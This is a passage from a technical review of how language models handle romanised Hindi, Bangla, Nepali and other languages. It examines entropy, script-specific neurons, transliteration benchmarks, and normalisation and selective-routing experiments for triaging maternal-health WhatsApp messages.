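The first version of the WhatsApp study includes a measurement of uncertainty. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy summarises how widely it spreads those probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and the result is in bits. If the model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two tokens, the entropy is 1 bit. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to a choice between $2^H$ equally likely tokens.

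Khullar and colleagues fed each message to two models one token at a time, recorded the entropy at every position and averaged the values. The table adds the equivalent number of equally likely tokens.

| Text | GPT-OSS-20B | Equivalent choice | Qwen2.5-14B | Equivalent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 bits | 30 tokens | 3.7 bits | 13 tokens |
| Native script | 3.6 bits | 12 tokens | 1.7 bits | 3 tokens |
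| Romanised | 5.6 bits | 49 tokens | 4.6 bits | 24 tokens |

Khullar and colleagues conclude that romanised text introduces uncertainty before the model begins to reason about triage. But high entropy alone can't cause the script gap. In both models, English has an entropy closer to that of romanised text than to that of native script, yet the five leading models scored between 76.5 and 82.4 on English messages, about as well as on native-script ones.

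One reason is that entropy measures how hard a message is to predict, whereas triage depends mostly on understanding it. A nurse who reads "my baby has" can't tell whether the next word will be "fever" or "hiccups", but she understands either word once she sees it.

Comparing entropy per token between scripts is also misleading because tokens cover different amounts of text. When a tokeniser splits a character into bytes, the later bytes are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers the average. Multiplying entropy per token by the number of tokens per character roughly corrects for this. Qwen2.5-14B has essentially the same tokeniser as Qwen-3-4B, for which Jawad and colleagues measured 1.07 tokens per character in Bangla script and 0.40 in romanised text. At those rates, Qwen2.5-14B's entropy is about 1.8 bits per character in both scripts. The same correction for GPT-OSS-20B,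 using the rates for GPT-4o-mini, gives 1.8 bits per character for native script and 2.0 for romanised text.

These are only estimates, because the rates come from Bangla and the messages are in other languages. Still, much or even most of the difference in entropy may come from token size.

A better measure would be how improbable the model found the tokens the sender wrote, summed over the whole message so that token size matters less. Researchers could then check whether the model mislabels the more surprising messages more often. Khullar and colleagues averaged entropy by script and did not compare it with errors on individual messages.

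### Separate units for separate scripts

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They wanted to find out whether the parts of a model that respond to Hindi respond to the language itself or only to the Devanagari script.

They began with neurons, the individual numbers that a model calculates in each layer. They measured how often each neuron was active on text in each language, scaled its rates to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy. Entropy is high for a neuron that is equally active in every language and low for one that is active almost only in Hindi. After discarding neurons that were rarely active in any language, they kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They also ran a similar analysis on sparse features, which are combinations of neurons that another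 program extracts because they are easier to interpret.

Verma and colleagues did this for sentences in native script and again for the same sentences after a program had romanised them. They compared the resulting sets $A$ and $B$ with Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. Across languages that don't normally use Latin letters, it was typically below 0.3. It was about 0.11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 for the larger Llama-3-8B. When the researchers shuffled the words but kept the script, the overlap was about 0.60. Changing the script therefore altered which units were active far more than changing the word order did.

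Verma and colleagues describe the sets for the two scripts as nearly disjoint, which is fair for the smaller model but too strong for the larger one. If the two sets are equal in size, a similarity of 0.11 means they share 20% of their units, and 0.25 means they share 40%.

The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero, so the models don't appear to process romanised Hindi as if it were English. The difference between scripts also doesn't appear to come only from the input tokens. If it did, the two versions should become much more similar as the model processes them, but in Llama-3.2-1B the overlap between scripts peaked at only about 0.3, in the middle layers.

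The researchers also tested whether these units affect what a model does. In Llama-3-8B, they took the neurons that responded to Devanagari Hindi but not to romanised Hindi and replaced their activity with values typical of English. The model's perplexity on Hindi, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose to 7.7 times its normal level. The same change had almost no effect when made to randomly chosen neurons, and little effect when made to neurons that responded to both scripts. This last result fits poorly with the paper's claim that a model depends most on units unaffected by changes in form, though the word-order experiments fit that claim better.

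These experiments show that script-specific neurons are important for producing Hindi in Devanagari, but they don't test how a model classifies romanised messages. Verma and colleagues also kept only neurons that distinguish between languages, so they left out any that respond to a meaning such as "bleeding" in every language.

Separate units might still explain why models mislabel some Hindi messages that they understand. Verma and colleagues suggest that a change of script could send text through different parts of a model, and that this may be why safety-related responses sometimes change with the language or script of a prompt. Script could similarly affect which triage label a model chooses even when it understands the symptom, although they did not study triage.

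But separation doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Verma and colleagues also had the models translate into English and scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare each translation with a human one.

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
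| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Verma and colleagues cite these scores as proof that the larger models understand romanised text, and conclude that a lack of training can't explain the low overlap. The argument is fairly convincing for Russian but much less so for Hindi, where the score drops by 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, and it fails for Marathi and Bengali.

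The Russian result is also evidence against separation as the main cause of poor performance. Overlap was low for Russian too, but the models translated romanised Russian nearly as well as Russian in its original script. A separate set of units may work well if it has had enough training. The amount of training probably also explains why the models performed better on romanised Hindi than on romanised Marathi, as other models did in the WhatsApp study.

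The spelling in this study also differed from what people type. Formal schemes write out vowels that Hindi speakers no longer pronounce, so करना ("to do") becomes *karanā*, or *karana* without the accent. Most people would type *karna* or *krna*. Some of the translation loss could come from the unfamiliar formal spellings.

### Models that read romanised text well

If a lack of training is the main cause, more training on romanised text should remove most of the difficulty. Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ROMANSETU* with Llama 2, a mostly English model from 2023. They collected about 500 million words of web text in each of five Indian languages, including Hindi and Marathi, and romanised it with the program IndicXlit. They trained one copy of Llama 2 on the romanised text and another on the native-script original, adding English text to both. Then they trained each copy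 to follow instructions in its own script.

The romanised version matched or outperformed the native-script version in tests of understanding, writing and translation, with its clearest advantage in writing. It also used far fewer tokens per word, 3.0 rather than 7.4 for Hindi and 3.4 rather than 18.4 for Gujarati. Husain and colleagues summarise this as a two- to fourfold reduction, although the reduction for Gujarati was more than fivefold.

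This success came partly from Llama 2's poor handling of native script. Its tokeniser had so few tokens for Indian scripts that it split words into tiny pieces, and Husain and colleagues didn't add any. Later tokenisers, such as those of GPT-4o and Gemma-4-4B, handle Indian scripts much better. Romanising text for a current model would therefore save far fewer tokens, and native script would compare better with it.

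Ebing and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training encoders that each had a tokeniser built for its own script. They still found no meaningful loss for romanised Hindi. Training a single encoder on romanised text in all six languages, where words from different languages can share tokens, also did little harm. It scored 76.5 on Hindi, compared with 77.6 for an encoder trained on all six native scripts, a difference within the normal variation between runs. However, English was not among the six languages, so the experiment didn't test confusions such as Hindi *me* with English *me*.

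Both groups of researchers used software to romanise the text for training and testing, and the Hindi encoders trained on URoman's output were also tested on it. IndicXlit imitates the way Hindi speakers type, but if it writes *karna* in the training data, it will normally write *karna* in the test data too. The model then learns the word from one spelling, as it does in Devanagari. A commercial model that receives a WhatsApp message has usually been trained on far less romanised text, in a mixture of spellings, and the message may contain a spelling it has hardly ever encountered.

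A smaller result from Husain and colleagues also suggests that familiarity matters. Before any extra training, Llama 2 translated Hindi into English better when the Hindi had been romanised with IndicXlit than with ITRANS, a formal scheme. ITRANS is reversible, so it loses no information, whereas IndicXlit merges sounds the way people do. IndicXlit's less precise spelling presumably worked better because it was closer to romanised text already on the internet.

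These experiments suggest that Latin letters themselves don't cause the script gap in Hindi. But they don't show that training on consistently spelled romanised text would prepare a model for irregular spellings such as *krna* or *teka*. Husain and colleagues' two versions of Llama 2 would allow a simple check. If the romanised version did well on messages in IndicXlit's spelling but much worse on the same messages as people had typed them, irregular spelling would be the main remaining obstacle.

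## Benchmarks of romanised and misspelt text outside triage

To test how well a model handles irregular spelling, researchers need text that people typed for their own purposes. Most public collections of romanised text instead contain native-script sentences that a paid annotator or a program rewrote in Latin letters. Researchers use these collections as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems, but a high score may be weak evidence that a system can handle a message like *Tika kb lgega isko* ("when will this one get the vaccine?").

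Five benchmarks cover some or all of the languages in the WhatsApp data. *Dakshina* (Roark and colleagues) and the larger *Aksharantar* are collections for transliteration. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) tests language identification, the task of naming the language of a text. *LinCE* (Aguilar, Kar and Solorio, 2020) and *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) contain code-mixed text.

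| Benchmark | Original text | Who romanised it | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakshina, Roark and colleagues | Wikipedia, 12 languages | Native speakers, one version per sentence | Restoring native script, predicting text |
| *Aksharantar* test set | Single words and names, 19 languages | Trained annotators | Restoring native script |
| Bhasha-Abhijnaanam, Madhani and colleagues | Dakshina sentences in 11 languages, other text in 10 more | Native speakers | Naming the language |
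| LinCE, Aguilar and colleagues | Twitter and Facebook posts in Hindi or Nepali with English | The people who posted | A label for each word |
| COMI-LINGUA, Sheth and colleagues | Hindi-English sentences from news sites, archives and earlier datasets | The original writers; annotators correcting a model's drafts for translation | Labels for words, the main language, translation |

None of these tests requires a system to judge how urgent a romanised message is, or even what its sender wants. Translation comes closest, because translating a sentence well requires understanding most of it.

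### Spelling by people and by software

Madhani and colleagues compared human and machine spelling directly. They found hardly any romanised text to train on, so they romanised native-script sentences with IndicXlit and used the result to train a system called IndicLID. In IndicLID, a fast classifier first classifies the text using short runs of letters. If its confidence is 60% or lower, a slower language model classifies the text instead.

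IndicLID correctly identified the language of 80.4% of the sentences that people had romanised. When Madhani and colleagues romanised the same test sentences by machine, using IndicXlit, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

IndicLID was trained on IndicXlit's output, so the machine-made test used spellings like those in its training data. A commercial language model is trained on a different mixture of text and might gain much less from IndicXlit's spellings, so the size of the difference doesn't carry over to triage. The difference still supports the suspicion that the 5.4-point gap on the HealthBench prompts, which GPT-4o romanised, is an underestimate.

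IndicLID made the most mistakes on inputs of fewer than ten words, and many health messages are that short. Madhani and colleagues had already removed about 7% of the Dakshina sentences, mostly fragments containing only names or English loanwords. That was reasonable for their purpose, because a word like *computer* doesn't show which language the writer is using, but a triage system still has to label a message of two English words.

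Many of the errors confused closely related languages, such as Hindi and Urdu or Konkani and Marathi. A service that chose its reply language automatically could therefore answer a Marathi speaker in Konkani. It would rarely make that kind of mistake with Kannada in native script, because the letters alone are almost enough to identify the language.

### When the script gives the answer away

Agarwal, Otten and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Script-Agnosticism and its Impact on Language Identification for Dravidian Languages*, tested how heavily a language classifier relies on script. They trained one on Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, each in its own script, and it correctly identified about 95% of sentences written in their usual script. When they rewrote the test sentences in the other three languages' scripts, the classifier got every Tamil, Telugu and Kannada sentence wrong because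 it had learned to identify languages by their letters.

Training on every sentence in all four scripts fixed this, and accuracy was about 96% in each script. The researchers also made noisier sentences by switching a quarter or more of the words to other scripts. Averaged across different amounts of mixing, the original classifier scored 50% and the one trained on all four scripts scored 99%. Guessing would give 25%.

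Part of that improvement came from using four times as much training text. When Agarwal and colleagues used about the same amount as for the original classifier, accuracy on the rewritten sentences was only 66%.

The experiment didn't include Latin letters, and the software converted the scripts almost letter for letter, so spelling didn't vary. The classifier was also far simpler than a modern language model. The result agrees with the experiments on romanised Hindi encoders, in which an unfamiliar script stopped being an obstacle once the model had trained on it. The experiment doesn't show how much training a model needs when each word has several spellings.

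### How annotators spell

Annotators sometimes shorten words or spell them inconsistently. Roark and colleagues told theirs to write each Wikipedia sentence in Latin letters as they normally would, and gave no further guidance on spelling. One annotator shortened *kam* ("less") to *km*, much as the sender of the pregnancy message shortened *karna* to *krna*. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) includes a Hindi test sentence that spells the word for "election" both *chunav* and *chunaav*.

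An annotator's task is still very different from a patient's, because the annotator romanises a finished sentence, usually on an encyclopaedic subject, while the patient may be worried about a sick baby. When Roark and colleagues had annotators turn the romanised sentences back into native script, on average only 5.4% of the characters differed from the original, and some of those differences were in punctuation or digits. People could evidently read the sentences with little trouble.

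*Aksharantar* controlled spelling more tightly. In early trials, annotators could enter up to ten spellings of a word, and some tried every possibility, including wrong ones. The project then lowered the limit to four and told annotators to avoid "frivolous variants", such as doubled vowels, unless they were important. *Khaana* and *khana* differ only by a doubled vowel. A program flagged likely mistakes by comparing consonants, but annotators could overrule it. A second person could reject a spelling or add one.

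These rules suit a dataset for phone keyboards, which mainly need to recognise common spellings. But they leave fewer rare spellings in the test, and those are probably the hardest for a language model.

Benchmarks may also differ from health messages in how English words are spelt. The annotators for *Aksharantar* were proficient in English, but some people who write to a maternity service are not. In Dakshina, the most common romanisation of an English loanword is usually its standard English spelling. For the Tamil form of "temple", annotators gave *temple* three times and *tempil* once. WhatsApp senders who write *manth* for "month" or *goindice* for "jaundice" may produce far more spellings like *tempil*. If so, the benchmark overstates how easy the most informative words in a health message are to recognise.

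The benchmarks' vocabulary, though, may be harder than that of real messages. A question about diet in pregnancy uses mostly frequent words, and IndicXlit restored 69.7% of frequent words in the *Aksharantar* test set, compared with 59.1% of a more varied sample, 43.4% of Indian names and 38.3% of foreign names. *Beyond Specialization* (2025) tested language models on about 123,000 word pairs from Dakshina and *Aksharantar*. It left out the varied sample, which was missing or incomplete for some languages, so most of its test words were common words or names.

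Benchmark text is therefore probably too easy in spelling and too hard in vocabulary. The easier spelling seems to be the more important problem for triage, but none of these datasets can show how far the two problems offset each other.

### Single words and whole sentences

Scores also depend on whether a system sees a word alone or in a sentence. Roark and colleagues used word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct version}}$$

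The best system got 50% of the Hindi words wrong when restoring them from a list in which rare spellings counted as much as common ones. On full Wikipedia sentences, where common words recur, converting one word at a time gave an error rate of about 25%. Also using the likelihood of words occurring together reduced this to 11%. A benchmark of isolated words therefore makes romanised Hindi look much less readable than it is, since most messages provide some context.

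The paired sentences in Dakshina also allow a fairer measure of how predictable each script is. The entropy figures in the WhatsApp study were hard to compare because tokens cover different amounts of text in different scripts. Roark and colleagues avoid this by adding up the model's surprise over a whole sentence and dividing by the same number for both versions:

$$\text{bits per native character} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{\text{characters in the native-script version}}$$

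Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the character that actually came next. A higher value for the romanised version means the same sentence was harder for the model to predict in Latin letters.

### Posts that people typed themselves

LinCE avoids the problem of annotators' spelling because its romanised text comes from social media. It has 13,011 Nepali-English posts and 7,421 Hindi-English posts for language identification, and smaller Hindi-English sets for labelling names and parts of speech. But researchers score all of these tasks word by word.

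Multilingual BERT, an early language model, correctly identified the language of 96.4% of the words in the Hindi-English posts and 96.6% in the Nepali-English ones. This task doesn't require much understanding, because a model can label *krna* as non-English without having learned that it means "to do". The Hindi-English posts also contain nearly three times as many English words as Hindi ones, and fewer than half of the posts mix the two languages.

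The only LinCE task that labels whole posts asks whether Spanish-English posts are positive, negative or neutral. Multilingual BERT was right only 60.2% of the time, although it identified the language of 98.5% of the words in another set of Spanish-English posts. The two sets contain different posts, but the gap shows that accuracy at labelling words is a poor guide to whether a model understands a message. Irregular romanisation can't explain the low score, because Spanish has a standard spelling in Latin letters.

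COMI-LINGUA is newer and much larger, with 125,613 annotated instances across its five tasks. Sheth and colleagues removed abusive text, sentences in a single language and any sentence with fewer than five tokens. The length and single-language filters would both exclude *Tika kb lgega isko*, which has four words, none of them English. In the first version of the WhatsApp study, models did worst on purely romanised messages like this one.

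The way Sheth and colleagues made the labels also affects the scores. Software proposed most of them, and annotators corrected its mistakes. For parts of speech, the CodeSwitch library supplied the first labels and annotators changed about 15%. CodeSwitch then scored an F1 of 88.2 on the finished test. The best language model scored 70.1 without a worked example in the prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.3 with one. CodeSwitch may well be good at this task, but it also had an advantage because the correct answers were based on its own output. Llama 3.3 had a similar advantage in translation because it drafted the reference translations. Without worked examples, it scored highest for all three kinds of output: English, romanised Hindi and Devanagari.

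Some low scores seem to occur because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. When Sheth and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, GPT-4o's score for translating into English rose from 28.8 to 50.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 for finding names rose from 56.7 to 85.0. The example probably helped by showing what form the answer should take, since one example can't teach a model much Hindi.

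The translation task also required models to write romanised Hindi. Without a worked example, all six language models scored lower on this than on writing Devanagari. The gap was small for GPT-4o (27.4 against 31.9) and large for Gemini 1.5 Flash (28.9 against 56.9). Scoring by match to a reference translation exaggerates this gap. A model can lose points for writing *nahin* where the annotator wrote *nahi* ("no"), so a human reader is needed to judge romanised writing properly.

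### Romanised replies from newer models

Sharma and colleagues took 142 English questions and their English replies from OpenAssistant, a public set of chatbot conversations. They had four models each produce romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada versions of every question and reply, and assessed the results using both automatic scores and human readers. Because the models were given the content, the test covers how they write romanised text, not whether they can decide what to tell someone.

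The table shows how many of the 142 replies in each language failed in each of two ways. "Wrong script" means the reply contained at least one character from a non-Latin script. "English copy" means the model returned the English reply unchanged.

| Model | Wrong script: Hindi | Telugu | Kannada | English copy: Hindi | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
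| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 24 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 19 |

Gemini's 24 Telugu replies are 16.9% of the total, and some contained whole paragraphs in Telugu script. Gemini also put a Russian word into one Telugu reply and Telugu letters into a Kannada one. Qwen failed by leaving the text in English, although a few of its copies were legitimate because the prompt was about correcting English. It also sometimes repeated the same words until it reached the length limit. The table's 19 Kannada copies for Qwen are 13.4% of replies, but Sharma and colleagues also give 16.2%, perhaps because that figure includes near-copies.

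### Perfect scores for English copies

One of the automatic scores came from BGE-M3, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, representing its meaning. The score is the cosine similarity between the vector $a$ of the English original and the vector $b$ of the romanised reply:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Vector similarity and BERTScore both measure how close a text is to the English original. Identical texts have identical vectors, so Qwen's copies of the English scored 1.000 on vector similarity, while its genuine romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. BERTScore also gave the copies 1.000.

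Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by giving zero to every empty, copied, repetitive or wrong-script reply. This is sensible, but they overstate its effect. Leaving out the 25 of 142 replies that scored zero would raise Gemini's Telugu score from 0.630 to about 0.76. They write that it would rise to about 0.82, close to GPT-5.5's 0.794.

BGE-M3 may also handle romanised text poorly, as it did with romanised search queries in a study cited by Gharami and colleagues. Some of the low scores for Kannada could therefore come from the scoring model rather than from bad replies. The human ratings support this slightly, since Kannada scored just above Telugu (7.11 against 6.89 out of 12), while BGE-M3 gave three of the four models lower scores in Kannada.

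### What the human ratings can support

Native speakers rated 72 of the replies for naturalness, grammar, word choice, tone and usability. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 out of 12, Claude Opus 4.8 9.30, Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.91 and Qwen3.5-35B 4.48. The average BGE-M3 scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude differed by only 0.004, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that this automatic score understated the real difference by a factor of 357.

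That number compares points out of 12 with points out of 1. On a common scale, the difference is about 30 times. The comparison is still unfair because the automatic averages cover all 142 replies per language, while the human averages cover a small selection that the researchers chose partly for likely failures. If that selection was split evenly, each model had 18 rated replies, and two or three complete failures would be enough to create the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

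Each language also had only one rater, so it is unknown how far another Telugu speaker would have agreed. A strict Telugu rater and a lenient Kannada rater could be enough to explain the order of those two languages. Qwen's very low ratings are more convincing because they match countable failures. The ranking of the other three models is much less certain.

### Why a health service needs readable replies

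A triage label decides which queue a message joins, but the sender sees only the reply. Whether the sender can read that reply matters most for messages labelled Insufficient Information, because an unreadable follow-up question is no better than a late one. An English copy of the question would not help someone who knows only a few English words.

A readable reply can still be hard to follow if its language is too formal. The raters described some of Gemini's replies as too formal, and its Hindi used bookish phrases such as *saanskritik mahatva* ("cultural importance"). A health service also has to get small words right, and a similarity score could easily miss the difference between "come today if the bleeding continues" and "come if the bleeding continues".

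A romanised reply may not be the best response to every romanised message. Many people type in Latin letters because it is faster, but that advantage doesn't apply to reading. Gharami and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which reading romanised Hindi took more effort than reading Devanagari or English. The study was small and took place in a laboratory, but it suggests that some people who write *krna* would rather read करना. Others may never have learned to read the native script fluently, so a service would do better to ask people which script they prefer than to copy the one they used.

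### Hate speech in romanised Bangla

Wrong labels can also do harm in hate speech detection. BanTH, a dataset that Gharami and colleagues review, contains about 37,300 romanised Bangla samples from YouTube comments, covering several categories of hate speech. Its makers found that models did better on noisy text if they had first trained on transliterated Bangla. This fits the evidence that a model's familiarity with romanised text matters more than the letters themselves.

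BanTH has an important advantage over Dakshina because YouTube users chose the spellings. But it can't measure a script gap without native-script versions of the same romanised comments. Hate speech may also be easier to spot than a medical emergency when it contains a familiar insult, and harder when it relies on sarcasm or local politics. A score on BanTH therefore can't replace a score on triage, or on messages about self-harm or a flood, where one missed call for help could be fatal.

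Romanised text from the web could also bias a classifier towards false alarms. CC-100, a large collection of web text, includes romanised versions of four Indian languages, but Madhani and colleagues report that a manual check found a lot of profanity in it. A model whose romanised Hindi training data comes mostly from abusive comments might treat the spelling itself as a sign of abuse. Researchers could test this possibility by giving a hate-speech classifier the same harmless sentences in Roman and native script.

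### Arabic in Latin letters

Speakers of Arabic dialects also often type in Latin letters. Roark and colleagues point out that these dialects lack a standard spelling in Arabic script too. Comparing the two scripts would therefore involve two irregular spellings, whereas Hindi has a fairly stable spelling in its own script.

Closely related varieties are also hard to tell apart. In the part of LinCE that mixes Egyptian Arabic with Modern Standard Arabic, multilingual BERT labelled 84.1% of words correctly, compared with more than 96% for each pair that includes English. Aguilar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two varieties share many words. The same problem probably contributes to IndicLID's confusion between romanised Hindi and Urdu.

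Dialectal Arabic could help separate the causes of the script gap, because people spell it irregularly in both Arabic script and Latin letters. If a model did much better on a dialect in Arabic script than in Latin letters, the lack of a standard spelling couldn't be the whole explanation. Researchers would still need to check that spelling varied by a similar amount in each script, and that the model had seen similar amounts of both in training.

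## Experiments in closing the gap

Transliteration scores don't measure whether a repair makes triage safer. A direct test is to change how a system handles romanised messages and see whether the labels improve. Khullar and colleagues tested two such changes on the WhatsApp messages. They converted messages to native script or English before classification (normalisation), and they rechecked messages that a model had labelled Insufficient Information. Other researchers have trained models on romanised text, but mostly for tasks very different from triage.

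### Converting the message first

GPT-4o rewrote the romanised messages in native script and translated both the romanised and the native-script messages into English. GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B then classified the converted messages, with these weighted F1 scores.

| Messages | Form the model classified | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanised | As typed | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised | Native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
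| Romanised | English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Native script | As typed | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script | English | 77.9 | 75.1 |

Converting the romanised messages to native script raised GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points and Qwen3-80B's by 7.5. Both models then did about as well on the converted messages as on messages that people had typed in native script.

Like the parallel tests, conversion keeps the questions and correct labels the same, so it gives better evidence of how the form of writing affects scores than the original gap between romanised and native-script messages. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the converted messages than on the native-script ones, whereas it would still have scored lower if people who romanise asked harder questions. Romanised messages may be a little easier in content, in which case the original 2.6-point gap understated the harm done by their form. The 4.2-point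 gain from conversion is probably a better estimate of that harm.

The change of script accounts for only part of the gain. GPT-4o probably also standardised shortened spellings such as *krna* and resolved ambiguous words, so the experiment measures the effect of script and irregular spelling together. Qwen3-80B also received GPT-4o's interpretation of the text, and GPT-4o may be better at interpreting romanised text.

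That can't explain GPT-4o's improvement, since it was classifying its own conversions. It must have been able to interpret at least some of the messages it had mislabelled, which fits the earlier evidence that models sometimes interpret a message correctly and still give it the wrong label.

Translation into English helped about a point less than conversion to native script. That difference could be chance, since the margin of error is nearly 2 points either way if only one version, translated or converted, gets the right label for 15% of the messages. The effect on native-script messages is more informative. Translating them lowered Qwen3-80B's score by 3.1 points and GPT-4o's by 0.6. Khullar and colleagues suggest that translation loses clinical nuance, which is plausible, but they don't identify the missing details.

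Results from other tasks provide some support. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* cites one study in which standardising the spelling of romanised Nepali reviews improved sentiment classification, and another in which converting comments to Devanagari helped multilingual classifiers.

### Why a letter table fails

Jawad and colleagues' Bangla test seems to contradict these results. They restored the original script with a fixed table of letters, and both Mistral-7B and Gemini 3 Flash translated the restored text slightly worse than the romanised text.

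One experiment used a letter table to convert the text, and the other used a language model. Under the romanisation scheme in the Nepali study, पनि ("also") and पानी ("water") both become *pani*. A letter table converts *pani* the same way every time, so it gets one of the two words wrong, while a language model can use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

Ambiguous spellings like this are common. In a sample of 1,233 Nepali sentences, only 3.8% of the distinct romanised words stood for more than one original spelling, but they made up 13.8% of the running text. A letter table could not determine the original spelling of about one word in seven.

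The tasks also differed, and a few wrong words do less harm to a triage label than to a translation. Converting the WhatsApp messages with a letter table before classifying them would show how much of GPT-4o's success came from its use of context.

### Smaller models for conversion

A service may not want to pay for two calls to a large commercial model or send health messages to another company. Gharami and colleagues built a much smaller converter for Hindi and Bengali, with about 60 million parameters, and trained it on a single workstation.

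On the researchers' own test set, the model trained only on Hindi got 13% of words wrong, and the model trained only on Bengali got 25% wrong. If the Hindi errors were independent, only about a third of eight-word messages would have no errors. The models also made more errors on inputs of fewer than five words. Real messages could be harder, since software generated nearly all of the training pairs.

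The error rate understates how worrying some mistakes are. The converter wrote *kya hal hai* ("how's it going?") with हल ("solution") instead of हाल ("condition"). It turned *tum aa gaye* ("you arrived") into a different Hindi phrase with much the same meaning. That paraphrase is harmless, but a converter that swaps words could also replace a symptom with a milder one. Keeping the original message beside the converted one would let a reviewer notice such a change.

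It is hard to tell which converter is best. Gharami and colleagues compare their BLEU score of 73.15 with those of other systems, but the systems used different test sets, and some scores count matching characters while others count matching words. That choice alone can change the score a lot. One converter they review, based on Llama 3.1, scored 88.7 by character and 62.9 by word. They also claim to outperform earlier work, although one Bengali system in their comparison scored higher, at 78.9.

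Sentence context also seems to help smaller systems. Gharami and colleagues describe a study by Kirov and colleagues in which using context lowered the word error rate by 3.3 percentage points on data covering 12 South Asian languages. None of these studies tested triage, so a service would still need to check whether a small converter preserves the words that mark an emergency.

### Normalising every message

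Khullar and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompt, which they call script-aware prompting. In a single call, the model rewrites the message in clean native script, reasons about it step by step and then chooses a label. The table compares ordinary classification, script-aware prompting for every message, and selective routing, which uses script-aware prompting for only some messages.

| Model and method | F1, native | Emergency recall, native | F1, romanised | Emergency recall, romanised |
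|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 78.5 | 60.6 | 75.9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, script-aware for all | 77.7 | 53.9 | 77.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o, selective routing | 81.3 | 64.7 | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-80B, ordinary prompt | 78.2 | 65.4 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-80B, script-aware for all | 80.3 | 66.9 | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-80B, selective routing | 80.7 | 68.7 | 76.4 | 71.5 |

Using script-aware prompting for every message would be dangerous with GPT-4o, because the model would miss about 126 more of every 1,000 romanised emergencies than with the ordinary prompt.

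Khullar and colleagues attribute the loss to normalisation, but the new prompt also added reasoning, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. GPT-4o's recall also fell by 6.7 points on native-script messages, which needed no change of script. That suggests the reasoning or the tidying caused part of the loss. But in a comparison of prompts on 500 messages, asking for reasoning lowered GPT-4o's recall by only one point, from 61% to 60%.

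In plain conversion, GPT-4o first rewrites the message and then classifies it with the ordinary prompt. This method gave a higher F1 on romanised messages than script-aware prompting did (80.1 against 77.7). Khullar and colleagues report only F1 for plain conversion, not emergency recall. The method may not harm recall at all, but a service would have to measure that before relying on it.

### Selective routing

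Selective routing starts with the ordinary prompt and uses script-aware prompting only when the first label is Insufficient Information.

1. The model classifies the message exactly as the sender typed it.
2. If the label is Emergency or Non-Emergency, the system accepts it as final.
3. If the label is Insufficient Information, the model receives the message again with the script-aware prompt, and its second label is final.

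A second pass could help with the question about the eighth month of pregnancy, which GPT-4o labelled Insufficient Information. The model would write the question out in Devanagari and have another chance to choose Non-Emergency.

Routing raised emergency recall on romanised messages in every language, as this table shows.

| Language | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, script-aware for all | GPT-4o, routing | Qwen3-80B, ordinary | Qwen3-80B, script-aware for all | Qwen3-80B, routing |
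|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 70.1 | 56.3 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Kannada | 61.2 | 40.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 61.2 | 74.6 |
| Marathi | 52.4 | 54.0 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Nepali | 65.9 | 56.1 | 75.6 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Punjabi | 67.2 | 52.2 | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 76.1 |
| Telugu | 58.3 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 70.5 |

Some of these gains are based on very few messages. The Nepali percentages are consistent with a total of 41 romanised emergencies, so GPT-4o's improvement from 65.9% to 75.6% would mean four more emergencies classified correctly.

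Khullar and colleagues emphasise that routing didn't lower recall in any language. The design rules out a decrease if the first-pass labels stay the same, because the system keeps every Emergency label from the first pass, and any emergency that reaches the second pass is one the first pass missed. The size of the increase in recall is still a real finding.

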